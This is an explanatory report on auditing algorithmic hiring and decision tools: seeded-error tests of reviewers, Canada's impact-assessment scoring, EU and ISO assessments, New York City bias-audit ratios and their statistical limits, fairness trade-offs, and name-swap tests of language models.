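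Planting errors in live cases can harm real applicants. If the employer changes a recommendation and the recruiter doesn't notice, the applicant could lose an interview. The employer therefore has to hold those decisions until someone has restored the correct recommendation. Even that may be unacceptable where a delay could hurt someone, as with an urgent medical referral or a welfare payment. Copies of old applications with new names are safer, although recruiters may recognise them or become suspicious when they can't find the person online.

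The reviewers also deserve fair treatment. An employer can tell recruiters that it plants errors without saying when, and can use the results to improve training and screens instead of punishing individuals. Recruiters who fear punishment might override sound recommendations to be safe. Frequent tests could also make recruiters unusually alert, so the catch rate would overstate their normal performance.

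At 12 minutes per file, reviewing 100 planted files takes 20 hours and costs the employer $1,200. The employer also has to mark the planted files in its records, or they will distort its figures on applicants and on the tool. The most serious limit is that the employer must know the right answer for each planted file, so it can plant a misread diploma but not a rejection that reasonable recruiters would argue about. A good result therefore doesn't show that recruiters would notice unfair judgements, let alone a difference between men and women spread over thousands of files.

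### When reviewers get used to the tool

Testing how recruiters use a tool in the first week may not show how they will use it six months later. By then they may trust it too much, ignore it, or have learned when it is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. Their paper uses theory and simulations to separate the effect of using a tool for the first time from the effect of getting used to it.

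Suppose the employer randomly divides its recruiters into four groups and compares their decisions on the same day, six months after launch.

| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never seen the scores | 80% |
| Sees the scores for the first time today | 86% |
| Has seen the scores for six months | 78% |
| Saw the scores for six months, but not today | 77% |

The *immediate effect* is the difference between the second group and the first, or +6 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between the third group and the second, or −8 points. Together they give the total effect:

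−2 = 6 + (−8)

A one-off test with new users would show that the scores help, even though they now do harm. Recruiters in the fourth group do three points worse than those who never had the scores, so using the tool has weakened their own judgement. This is an example of what Wang and Baiocchi call the *skilling effect*.

The figures don't explain why performance fell, but seeded errors can help identify the cause. Recruiters who have come to trust the tool too much will override fewer wrong recommendations, while those who have begun to ignore it will override more correct ones. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews, and suggest either regular training or showing advice only when it is most likely to help.

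Many trials, including the Wisconsin trial, randomly choose the cases in which each person sees the advice. This can hide habituation. Suppose constant use of a tool makes a recruiter 20 points more likely to agree with it. If she sees its advice in only half her cases during the trial, she develops only half the habit, or 10 points. When the tool is right 90% of the time, each extra point of agreement adds 0.9 correct decisions per 100 and removes 0.1, a net gain of 0.8. A long trial would therefore underestimate the tool's eventual benefit to accuracy by about eight points. The Wisconsin researchers looked for effects carried over from earlier cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

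In this example, as the recruiter defers to the tool more, she becomes more accurate overall because the tool is usually right. She also becomes less likely to notice when it is wrong, which is what she is there to do. An employer that tracks only overall accuracy could see it improve while her review becomes a weaker safeguard.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all these effects by randomly assigning some people to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. In their simulations of growing automation bias, this design estimated the average effect more accurately than randomising cases did, but only with at least 175 decision-makers when the bias was strong and about 3,700 when it was weak.

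An employer with ten recruiters can't run such a trial, but it can spread its 100 seeded errors over the year. With 25 errors each quarter, the catch rate would have to fall by about 27 points between two quarters before the employer could be reasonably sure the drop wasn't due to chance. To detect smaller declines, it would need to plant more errors or combine several quarters.

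## What does an impact assessment involve, step by step?

An impact assessment starts before a system is in use, when the organisation has no results to measure and no reviewers to test. A team describes the planned system, predicts whom it could harm and how badly, and lists the safeguards. In Canada's federal government, the team's answers to a scored questionnaire determine whether a person has to make the final decision. The government publishes the questions, the scoring rules and the completed assessments, so outsiders can see how a department reached its result.

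### From first design to publication

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which writes management rules for Canada's federal departments, maintains a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and the result determines which safeguards the system needs. The department completes it again before launch to check that the answers still describe the system as built, then publishes this second version in English and French. After that, the department reviews the assessment on a schedule it chooses and updates it whenever the system's functions or scope change.

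One employee is unlikely to know all the answers. The Secretariat recommends a team that understands the service, the people who use it, the data and the software. The team must consult the department's lawyers before the department starts to develop or buy the system. It should also involve the privacy office and specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages, abilities and backgrounds.

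If a Canadian federal department bought the hiring tool from the employer example, its team would first write down which decision the score influences and how recruiters use it. It would then collect figures on who applies, information on where the CVs and training data come from, and any test results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes this assessment compulsory. Because the provider would hold much of the evidence, the directive also requires departments that license commercial software to keep the right to examine and test the software for an audit, investigation or court case.

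### How the answers become a score

The version of the tool published in October 2025 has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automation; disadvantaged groups among the users |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the software can do and who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs; whether it changes with use |
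| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision, such as hiring |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income; whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, sources and accuracy |

Another 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 75 *mitigation* points. Up to 10 of these points are for consultation, and up to 65 are for measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy.

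According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Treasury Board staff set the points for each question by judging how significant it is relative to the others. The data questions now carry slightly more weight than those about effects on people. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the designers have revised the scoring several times and call the assessment a work in progress. A later change gave more credit for consultation, which was worth only 2 of 46 mitigation points in early 2024.

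The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. It then divides the result by 169 to find the impact level.

| Level | Share of maximum | Expected impact | Final decision | Peer review before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Software may decide alone | At least one expert |
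| III | 51–75% | High | A person must decide | At least one expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A person must decide | At least two experts and two independent reports |

Systems at higher levels also need more senior approval. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the line between Levels II and III but proposed more human involvement above and below it. At the lower levels, staff would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the software. At the higher levels, they would have to check its recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

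### How one point can change the level

Suppose the employer uses the questionnaire voluntarily, as its open licence allows, and its hiring tool gets a raw score of 95. That is 56% of 169, or Level III. With 60 of the 75 mitigation points, exactly 80%, the employer can apply the deduction:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75/169 ≈ 48%

The tool falls to Level II. With 59 mitigation points, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. By the end of May 2026, the Secretariat had raised the maximum mitigation score to 77, which moves the threshold to 62 points, but reaching the threshold still lowers the tool by one level.

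In a federal department, that single point would determine whether a person has to make the final decision. A department could earn it with a modest measure. In the version of the assessment that departments used in early 2024, keeping a log of overrides earned one point and allowing overrides earned two. A department could therefore earn enough points to avoid the requirement that a person decide each case by letting its staff override the software.

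The deduction serves a reasonable purpose by encouraging departments to plan safeguards early. It can lower a system by only one level, and only if the raw score is slightly above a boundary. A system can fall from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between about 51% and 59%, or from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is between 76% and 88%. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would keep the incentive without the jump at 80%, although the boundaries between levels would still matter.

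### When the team doesn't know, or wants a low score

A team that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but not for risks, because an unknown risk is scored as low.

Suppose that 12 of the employer's 95 points come from three questions about the data. A less careful team might not know the answers and pick the lowest options. If those options are worth nothing, its raw score would be 83, or 49%, and the same tool would be at Level II without any safeguards. Completing the questionnaire again before launch should fill some of these gaps, but a provider that won't explain where its training data came from at the design stage may still refuse then.

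The department also scores itself, and it may want a low level because that means less work and fewer approvals. An earlier version of the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, stored the answers only on the user's computer, where the government could not see them. The Secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions, but the main independent check on the answers is peer review.

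### What a peer reviewer checks

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends allowing one to three months for a review. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience, and may come from universities, advocacy groups, companies or other parts of government.

The reviewer first compares the answers with the supporting documents and confirms the impact level. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* includes a question on whether any discrepancies point to a different level. If the assessment needs correcting, the reviewer should pause until the department has dealt with the problem.

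The reviewer then examines the quality of the data, the evidence from bias tests, the privacy and security measures, and whether the system works under realistic conditions. The reviewer should have access to the model where possible, but doesn't have to reproduce its results. A reviewer who relies on the department's bias test may therefore repeat any mistakes in it.

The final report separates major problems, which may require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. It goes to the senior official responsible for the programme. The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before the system goes live, and the guide encourages it to publish its response as well.

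The department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and advises departments to choose outsiders and avoid trading reviews with each other. A reviewer from outside the department can still be part of the government. Shared Services Canada, the federal agency that runs government computer networks, wrote the peer review summary in IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for software that sorts visitors' applications to extend their stay.

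Systems at Level I don't need peer review. If a department underestimates a system's risks and wrongly scores it at Level I, it can therefore skip review by an expert who might have noticed the mistake.

### A published assessment: software that scores interviews

In February 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published an assessment of its own hiring pilot, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a plan to test software from the company Knockri on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs.

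Candidates would record spoken answers to set questions. The software would transcribe each answer and compare the behaviours the candidate described with a list written for the job. A candidate who mentioned six of ten listed behaviours would score 60% on that question. The Secretariat hoped to reduce interviewer bias and save time. It estimated that interviewing 400 people in person would take more than 400 hours.

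The table compares this pilot's assessment with another published one, PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant that helps staff clear old cases of incorrect or delayed pay for federal employees. PSPC is the government's procurement department and also administers its payroll. The percentages use the maximum scores at the time, 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, from an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

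| | Hiring pilot | Pay assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 33 (26%) | 54 (43%) |
| Mitigation score | 37 (80%) | 38 (83%) |
| Score after 15% deduction | 28 (22%) | 46 (37%) |
| Level without deduction | II | II |
| Final level | I | II |

The hiring pilot earned just enough mitigation points to qualify for the deduction. With 36 points, or 78% of the maximum, it would have received no deduction and been placed in Level II.

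Two of its 37 points look doubtful. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat took one for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but expected to finish it in April 2024, two months after publishing these results. It has since published its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*. The other point was for removing identifying details from personal information, but the explanation mentions only deleting the information after five years or on request. Without either point, the pilot would have been at Level II, where the directive then required a peer review and a public notice.

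Some of the risk answers were generous too. The Secretariat said the system would not use personal information as input, but the input was candidates' recorded answers, which the same document elsewhere treats as personal information. It also said that scoring interviews required no judgement or discretion. PSPC answered yes to the same question and received four points. Six more risk points would have put the hiring pilot in Level II even with the deduction.

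The Secretariat rated the likely effect on candidates' economic interests as "little to no impact", reasoning that the number of job openings stays the same however an employer selects people. That rating fits the candidates as a group, but not someone who misses a job because the software misunderstood her answer. The rating made little difference to the score, however. In the pay assessment, a "moderate" effect on well-being scored only one point more than the lowest rating. If the economic question used the same scale, a moderate rating would have added one point to the hiring pilot's score, while connecting the software to other computer systems added four.

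The planned safeguards went well beyond what Level I required. A human resources adviser would review every candidate whatever the score, and candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead. Staff could listen to the recordings and override the system. The Secretariat also planned to compare the software's scores with those of human raters and, where technically feasible, across demographic groups. Before the pilot, the Secretariat's evidence that the software worked equally well for different groups came from Knockri. The Secretariat could have dropped most of these safeguards without breaking the rules for Level I, but because it planned them anyway, the case doesn't show that a low score leads to weak safeguards.

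### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a written assessment but no score. From December 2027, it will apply to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk system, and to organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that bought the hiring tool would have to complete an assessment.

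Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for what purpose;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific harms they could suffer, taking into account the provider's information;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including who will be responsible and how people can complain.

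The deployer must then report the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The deployer doesn't have to wait for approval or have an independent expert check its answers. It may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases but must update any part that is out of date.

The council would probably also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. If that assessment already covers one of the points Article 27 requires, the council can build on it. The GDPR assessment must consider whether the use of personal data is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 doesn't require. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the office would have had to justify its use of applicants' nationality as part of this assessment. Article 27 also covers harm to fundamental rights even where the handling of personal data is not the main problem.

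### The international standard

ISO/IEC 42005, which two international standards bodies published in 2025, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers the assessment and the arrangements around it, such as who carries it out, who approves the result and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer examination. The private employer could follow it even though neither Canada's directive nor Article 27 applies.

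| | Canada's assessment | EU Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Federal departments | Public bodies and some private deployers | Any organisation, voluntarily |
| Result | A score that sets the required safeguards | A description for the authority | A documented assessment |
| Independent check | Peer review from Level II | None required | For the organisation to decide |
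| Distinctive content | Reasons for automating, and what would happen without the system | Length and frequency of use; response if harm occurs | Benefits and harms together, including failures and foreseeable misuse |

The standard's attention to misuse could be particularly valuable to the employer. Recruiters might start using a score designed for one job to fill another, or reject applicants based on a tool meant only to set the order in which applications are read. A description of the tool's intended purpose would not reveal either problem. Canada's questionnaire comes closest to covering misuse, with a question about the risk that people will exploit the system. But the standard can't force an organisation to act on what it finds, whereas a high score on Canada's questionnaire brings binding requirements.

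### Can an assessment find harms that nobody expects?

The main theoretical objection to impact assessments is that the assessors choose which effects count and can't foresee the rest. Both Canadian examples support the first part of this objection. The Secretariat judged the effect on candidates' economic interests by the total number of jobs. PSPC explained its "moderate" rating for well-being by saying that its pay staff could expect less stress and more interesting work, but it didn't mention the well-being of employees whose pay cases had been open for over a year. Neither department hid its reasoning, but in each case the people with the most to lose had little influence on the rating.

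Consultation can help if the team consults the right people. For the hiring pilot, the Secretariat listed consultations with academics and international organisations, but none with candidates or groups representing them. It still received the point for external consultation under the scoring used at the time.

The second part of the objection is harder to answer, because few assessors would predict that a tool will misclassify one country's engineering diploma as a school certificate, or that a later update will lower women's scores. Only tests and results from the live system are likely to reveal such problems. An assessment can still require the organisation to look for them. The Secretariat, for example, planned to compare scores across demographic groups.

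In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst defends impact assessments, with reservations. Selbst says they have two purposes: to make designers consider social effects early enough to change the system, and to leave records from which policymakers can learn. In the short term, Selbst expects companies' fear of liability and pursuit of profit to weaken the effect on design. Policymakers can still learn from the records even if companies comply only in part, and the habit of documenting decisions may gradually change how developers work.

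Early questions are useful even when the employer can't predict the exact harm. If the employer asks before signing the contract how the tool handles foreign qualifications, it can send those applications to a recruiter or make the provider correct the software first. If it asks only after a year of rejections, it would have to search through old files.

Canada's published assessments don't show how often this happens, because departments are only required to publish the version they complete before launch. Comparing it with the design-stage version would show which answers changed, but not whether the questionnaire caused the change. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* already offers assessments in a machine-readable format, including one for study permit extensions that the immigration department released in November 2025. If departments added their first versions, researchers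 could compare the two versions across dozens of systems.

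## How is bias measured, and what can a bias audit miss?

Auditors usually measure bias by comparing how often a tool recommends people from different groups. New York City requires this comparison for some hiring tools. The comparison can show a gap but not its cause, and it is unreliable when a group is small or when many applicants haven't stated their sex or race. It can also miss differences in accuracy, because a tool can recommend men and women equally often but make far more mistakes about women.

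### What New York City makes employers calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out which tools are covered and what the auditor calculates. The law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors doesn't need an audit.

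If the tool recommends or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of the group that goes forward. If it only produces scores, the auditor calculates the *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants. The *impact ratio* is a group's rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The auditor must calculate these ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

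Suppose the employer with 10,000 applications sets a lower cut-off the following year, when 6,000 men and 4,000 women apply. The tool recommends 3,000 of the men and 1,600 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

The scoring rate can hide a gap, because few employers use the median as their cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33.

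The city took its groups from the EEO-1, a report in which larger American employers give the sex and race of their workers. EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the report. The agency's commissioners voted two to one on 8 December to end it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may have to rewrite its definition of the groups, which refers to the report.

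### Is 0.80 a pass mark?

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a low one. Many readers of these audits still look for a ratio of at least 0.8. *Understanding Your Assessment*, a pymetrics summary for employers, labels anything lower "potential adverse impact". The figure comes from the federal four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb rather than a strict cutoff.

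The text published by the EEOC (2024) allows exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance.

The rule also differs from the legal test for discrimination, which comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the test's three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally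 effective alternative with less impact. An employer can therefore win with a ratio of 0.70 or lose with one of 0.85.

In the same opinion, issued in June 2026, the Justice Department's legal advisers call the federal guidelines unconstitutional. They argue that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results alone, and so push them to take race into account when they hire. In their view, disparate-impact law should cover only practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion doesn't bind the courts. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to withdraw its guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The withdrawal would not change Title VII. Local Law 144 would also remain in force, since the city's rule contains its own formula.

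The same gap between groups can pass or fail the 0.8 rule of thumb, depending on how many people the tool recommends. In the example, the women's rate is ten percentage points below the men's. If the tool recommended 90% of men and 80% of women, that gap would give a ratio of 0.89. At 20% and 10%, the ratio would be 0.50. A tool that recommends nearly everyone will rarely have a ratio below 0.8, even if most of the people it rejects are women.

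### How much of the gap could be chance?

If the tool had recommended one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.7995, just under four-fifths. The ratio is exact for this year's 10,000 applicants, but the employer also wants to know how the tool would treat similar applicants next year, and the ratio is only an estimate of that.

Say the tool recommends *a* of *n* women and *b* of *m* men, which gives a ratio *R*. The usual 95% interval runs from *R* ÷ *k* to *R* × *k*, where:

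*k* = e^(1.96 × *s*) and *s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

With 1,600 of 4,000 women and 3,000 of 6,000 men, *s* is about 0.023 and the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84. The interval lies well below 1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. The interval also includes 0.8, so the tool's underlying ratio could be above or below 0.8.

If the tool recommends 16 of only 40 applicants from one ethnic group and 3,000 of 6,000 from another, the ratio is again 0.80, but the interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.17. The tool might slightly favour the smaller group, or it might recommend its members at little more than half the other group's rate. The city's rule doesn't require intervals, so an audit can print this ratio beside the earlier one as if they were equally reliable.

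Very large groups cause the opposite problem. With 6,000 men and 4,000 women, a gap between 50% and 47% is statistically significant, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.94. This is why the federal guidelines also take into account whether a small gap matters in practice.

The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary explains why and still gives the group's size and rate. An auditor could therefore leave out the group of 40. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure. An auditor may leave out 190 people among 10,000, even though they would give a fairly informative interval of 0.67 to 0.95 if the tool recommended 76 of them. Yet the auditor must include both groups of four in the rule's own example of a scoring tool, which rates 168 applicants for "culture fit".

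Groups that small can distort every other group's ratio, because each ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. If all 168 applicants had an even chance of scoring above the median, there would be a 12% chance that everyone in at least one of the groups of four scored above it. That group's scoring rate would be 100%, so a group with the expected rate of 50% would get a ratio of 0.50.

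### When applicants don't state their sex or race

The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, points out that employers often depend on applicants to report their own sex and race. If another 1,000 people applied to the employer without stating their sex, the city would require the audit to report how many there were but would leave them out of the rates.

If all 1,000 unknown applicants were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 1,600/5,000 = 0.32 and the ratio 0.64. If the tool recommended every one, the rate would be 2,600/5,000 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.04. Women would then have the higher selection rate, so the city's formula would give them 1.00 and the men 0.96. These applicants create far more uncertainty than chance does.

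Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), used this method on audits published under Local Law 144. For a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *a*, and *x* applicants whose group is unknown, their bounds are:

*a*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*a* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the best-performing group's reported rate gives the bounds on the ratio. The formula assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. If only 400 of the 1,000 were women, the same share as among the known applicants, and the men's rate stayed at 0.50, the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91.

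The auditor also knows the tool's results for the 1,000 applicants whose sex is not on record. Gerchick and colleagues recommend using such results to tighten the bounds, but here they would help only a little. If the tool recommended 460 of the 1,000, the ratio could still be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.01, since those 460 might all be men or all be women. Persuading more applicants to state their sex would improve the audit more than any formula would.

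### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit that employers, providers and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one kind of job as one audit.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. These low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared all men with all women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

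A full audit contains 23 ratios, and some will be low by chance, particularly those for small groups, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. Wright and colleagues' earlier study of 13 reports, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. If each of 23 ratios had a 4% chance of being low, independently of the others, 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

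Ratios above 0.8 aren't reassuring either, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Several had far more applicants with missing data than without. Where an audit disclosed how many there were, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on the true ratios. By their widest bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data were distributed like the others.

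Three-quarters of the reports used *historical data*, meaning results for real applicants. Another 16% used *test data*, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. The city allows test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, but it doesn't say how to produce test data. Some auditors invented applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats anyone. In another case, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

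Historical data can mislead too, because the city lets employers that use the same tool share one audit and pool their applicants. For example, a tool might recommend 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women at a large employer and, with different settings, 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at a small one. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00 at the large employer and 0.50 at the small one. When the applicants are pooled, the rates are 50% for men and 47.7% for women, so both employers can publish a ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for HireVue's tools seemed to include results from the same analyses.

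Some problems were more basic. The job was missing from 62% of the audits, and 54% had at least one ratio above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors left out small groups when finding the highest rate, and others interpreted the rule differently.

The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using their tools or posted the new audit where the researchers didn't find it. Some of the 13 follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit and therefore to include no new applicants.

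Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter audits. The researchers published their data and code, so others can check the counts. The employers that published nothing are a larger source of uncertainty, because their tools may be better or worse than these.

### Equal selection rates, unequal mistakes

Even a complete audit of real applicants would only compare how often the tool recommends people from each group, not whether it recommends the right people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group could do the job well.

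| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable for the job | 50 | 50 |
| Recommended | 40 | 40 |
| Recommended and suitable | 36 | 24 |
| Suitable but rejected | 14 | 26 |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but the tool rejects 52% of the suitable women and only 28% of the suitable men. Among the candidates it recommends, 90% of the men can do the job, compared with 60% of the women. A recruiter who interviews these candidates might wrongly conclude that women are weaker candidates, when the tool is worse at judging women.

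Selection rates are popular with regulators partly because an auditor needs only each person's group and the tool's result to calculate them. Error rates also depend on which rejected applicants were suitable, which employers rarely know. But an audit of selection rates doesn't measure the quality of a tool's choices, so a tool that picked applicants by lottery would do very well. The NYCLU likewise criticizes audits under Local Law 144 for not evaluating whether a tool measures the abilities a job requires.

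### Why can't a tool be fair by every measure?

If the employer did know who was suitable, it might ask for equal *error rates*, so that a suitable person's chance of being recommended is the same in every group, and an unsuitable person's chance is too. It might also ask for *calibration*, where a given score implies the same chance of being suitable in every group. If the system gives only a yes or no, calibration requires that the same share of recommended people be suitable in each group.

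The two requests conflict when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of suitable people. In the table, 50 of the 100 applicants in group A are suitable, compared with 20 of the 100 in group B. The last two columns show two ways of treating group B, while group A's results stay the same.

| | Group A | Group B: equal error rates | Group B: equal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
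| Suitable people | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Suitable and recommended | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Share of suitable people recommended | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable people recommended | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of recommended people who are suitable | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With equal error rates, a recommendation is right 80% of the time in group A but only half the time in group B. Group B has so many unsuitable applicants that the same 20% error rate produces as many wrong recommendations as right ones. To make recommendations equally trustworthy in both groups, the tool must wrongly recommend a much smaller share of unsuitable applicants in group B than in group A, so the error rates are no longer equal.

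No cleverer tool can escape this, because the quantities are tied together. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of suitable people recommended, *v* the share of recommended people who are suitable and *f* the share of unsuitable people recommended, then:

*f* = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *t* and *v* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, *f* must also differ, unless the tool never recommends an unsuitable person or never recommends a suitable one. Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the researchers who studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, published this relationship in 2017.

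In 2016 ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk score had labelled Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

Both versions of the tool in the table fail the four-fifths rule on a third measure, the impact ratio. To raise that ratio to 1.00 by recommending 50 people from group B, the employer would have to include at least 30 unsuitable people.

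Which measure should come first depends on whom the errors harm. In bail decisions, the worst mistake may be to label a harmless person dangerous, and it would be a grave injustice if this happened to 5% of harmless people in one group and 20% in another. In hiring, the corresponding mistake is to interview an unsuitable person, which takes some of the employer's time. A suitable person who never gets an interview loses much more, so an employer has good reason to start by comparing the share of suitable people recommended in each group.

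All of this assumes that the base rate is correct. An employer usually judges who was suitable from managers' ratings or from who stayed in the job. If managers underrated group B in the past, the true number of suitable people may be 35 rather than 20. A tool that looks calibrated against the ratings will then reproduce the managers' mistake.

### What happens before and after the score

The tool's ratio of 0.80 covers only one step in hiring. Suppose recruiters then interview 600 of the 3,000 recommended men (20%) and 240 of the 1,600 recommended women (15%), a ratio of 0.75. Over both steps, 10% of male applicants and 6% of female applicants get an interview, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.60, the product of 0.80 and 0.75. An audit of the tool's recommendations alone would still show 0.80. People can also narrow a gap, as the Danish recruiters did when they chose from their software's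 list.

Under the federal guidelines, if the whole selection process for a job shows no adverse impact, agencies normally don't challenge its separate steps. This "bottom line" approach guides enforcement, but in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the US Supreme Court held that a fair overall result is no defence against claims by people whom one discriminatory step excluded. An employer therefore needs impact ratios for each step as well as for the whole process.

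Neither figure covers people who never applied. If the job advertisement mainly reached men, or its wording discouraged women, the few women who applied might have been unusually well qualified, and the tool might have recommended them at a high rate. Local Law 144 also leaves out age and disability, so an audit that met all its requirements would have missed the alleged age discrimination in the Workday case.

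### Changing only the name

A different kind of test checks what the tool would have done if the same application had come from someone else. Social scientists first tried this on people. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more calls from employers than those with typically Black names.

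The method suits language models, which read the whole text of an application and may react to a name without being told to. An auditor can cheaply test thousands of copies of an application before any real person has applied, and without knowing any applicant's sex or race. Auditors can also vary details other than names. In 2024 Kate Glazko and colleagues added disability-related awards and activities to a CV and found that GPT-4 tended to rank the expanded version below the original, although it listed more achievements.

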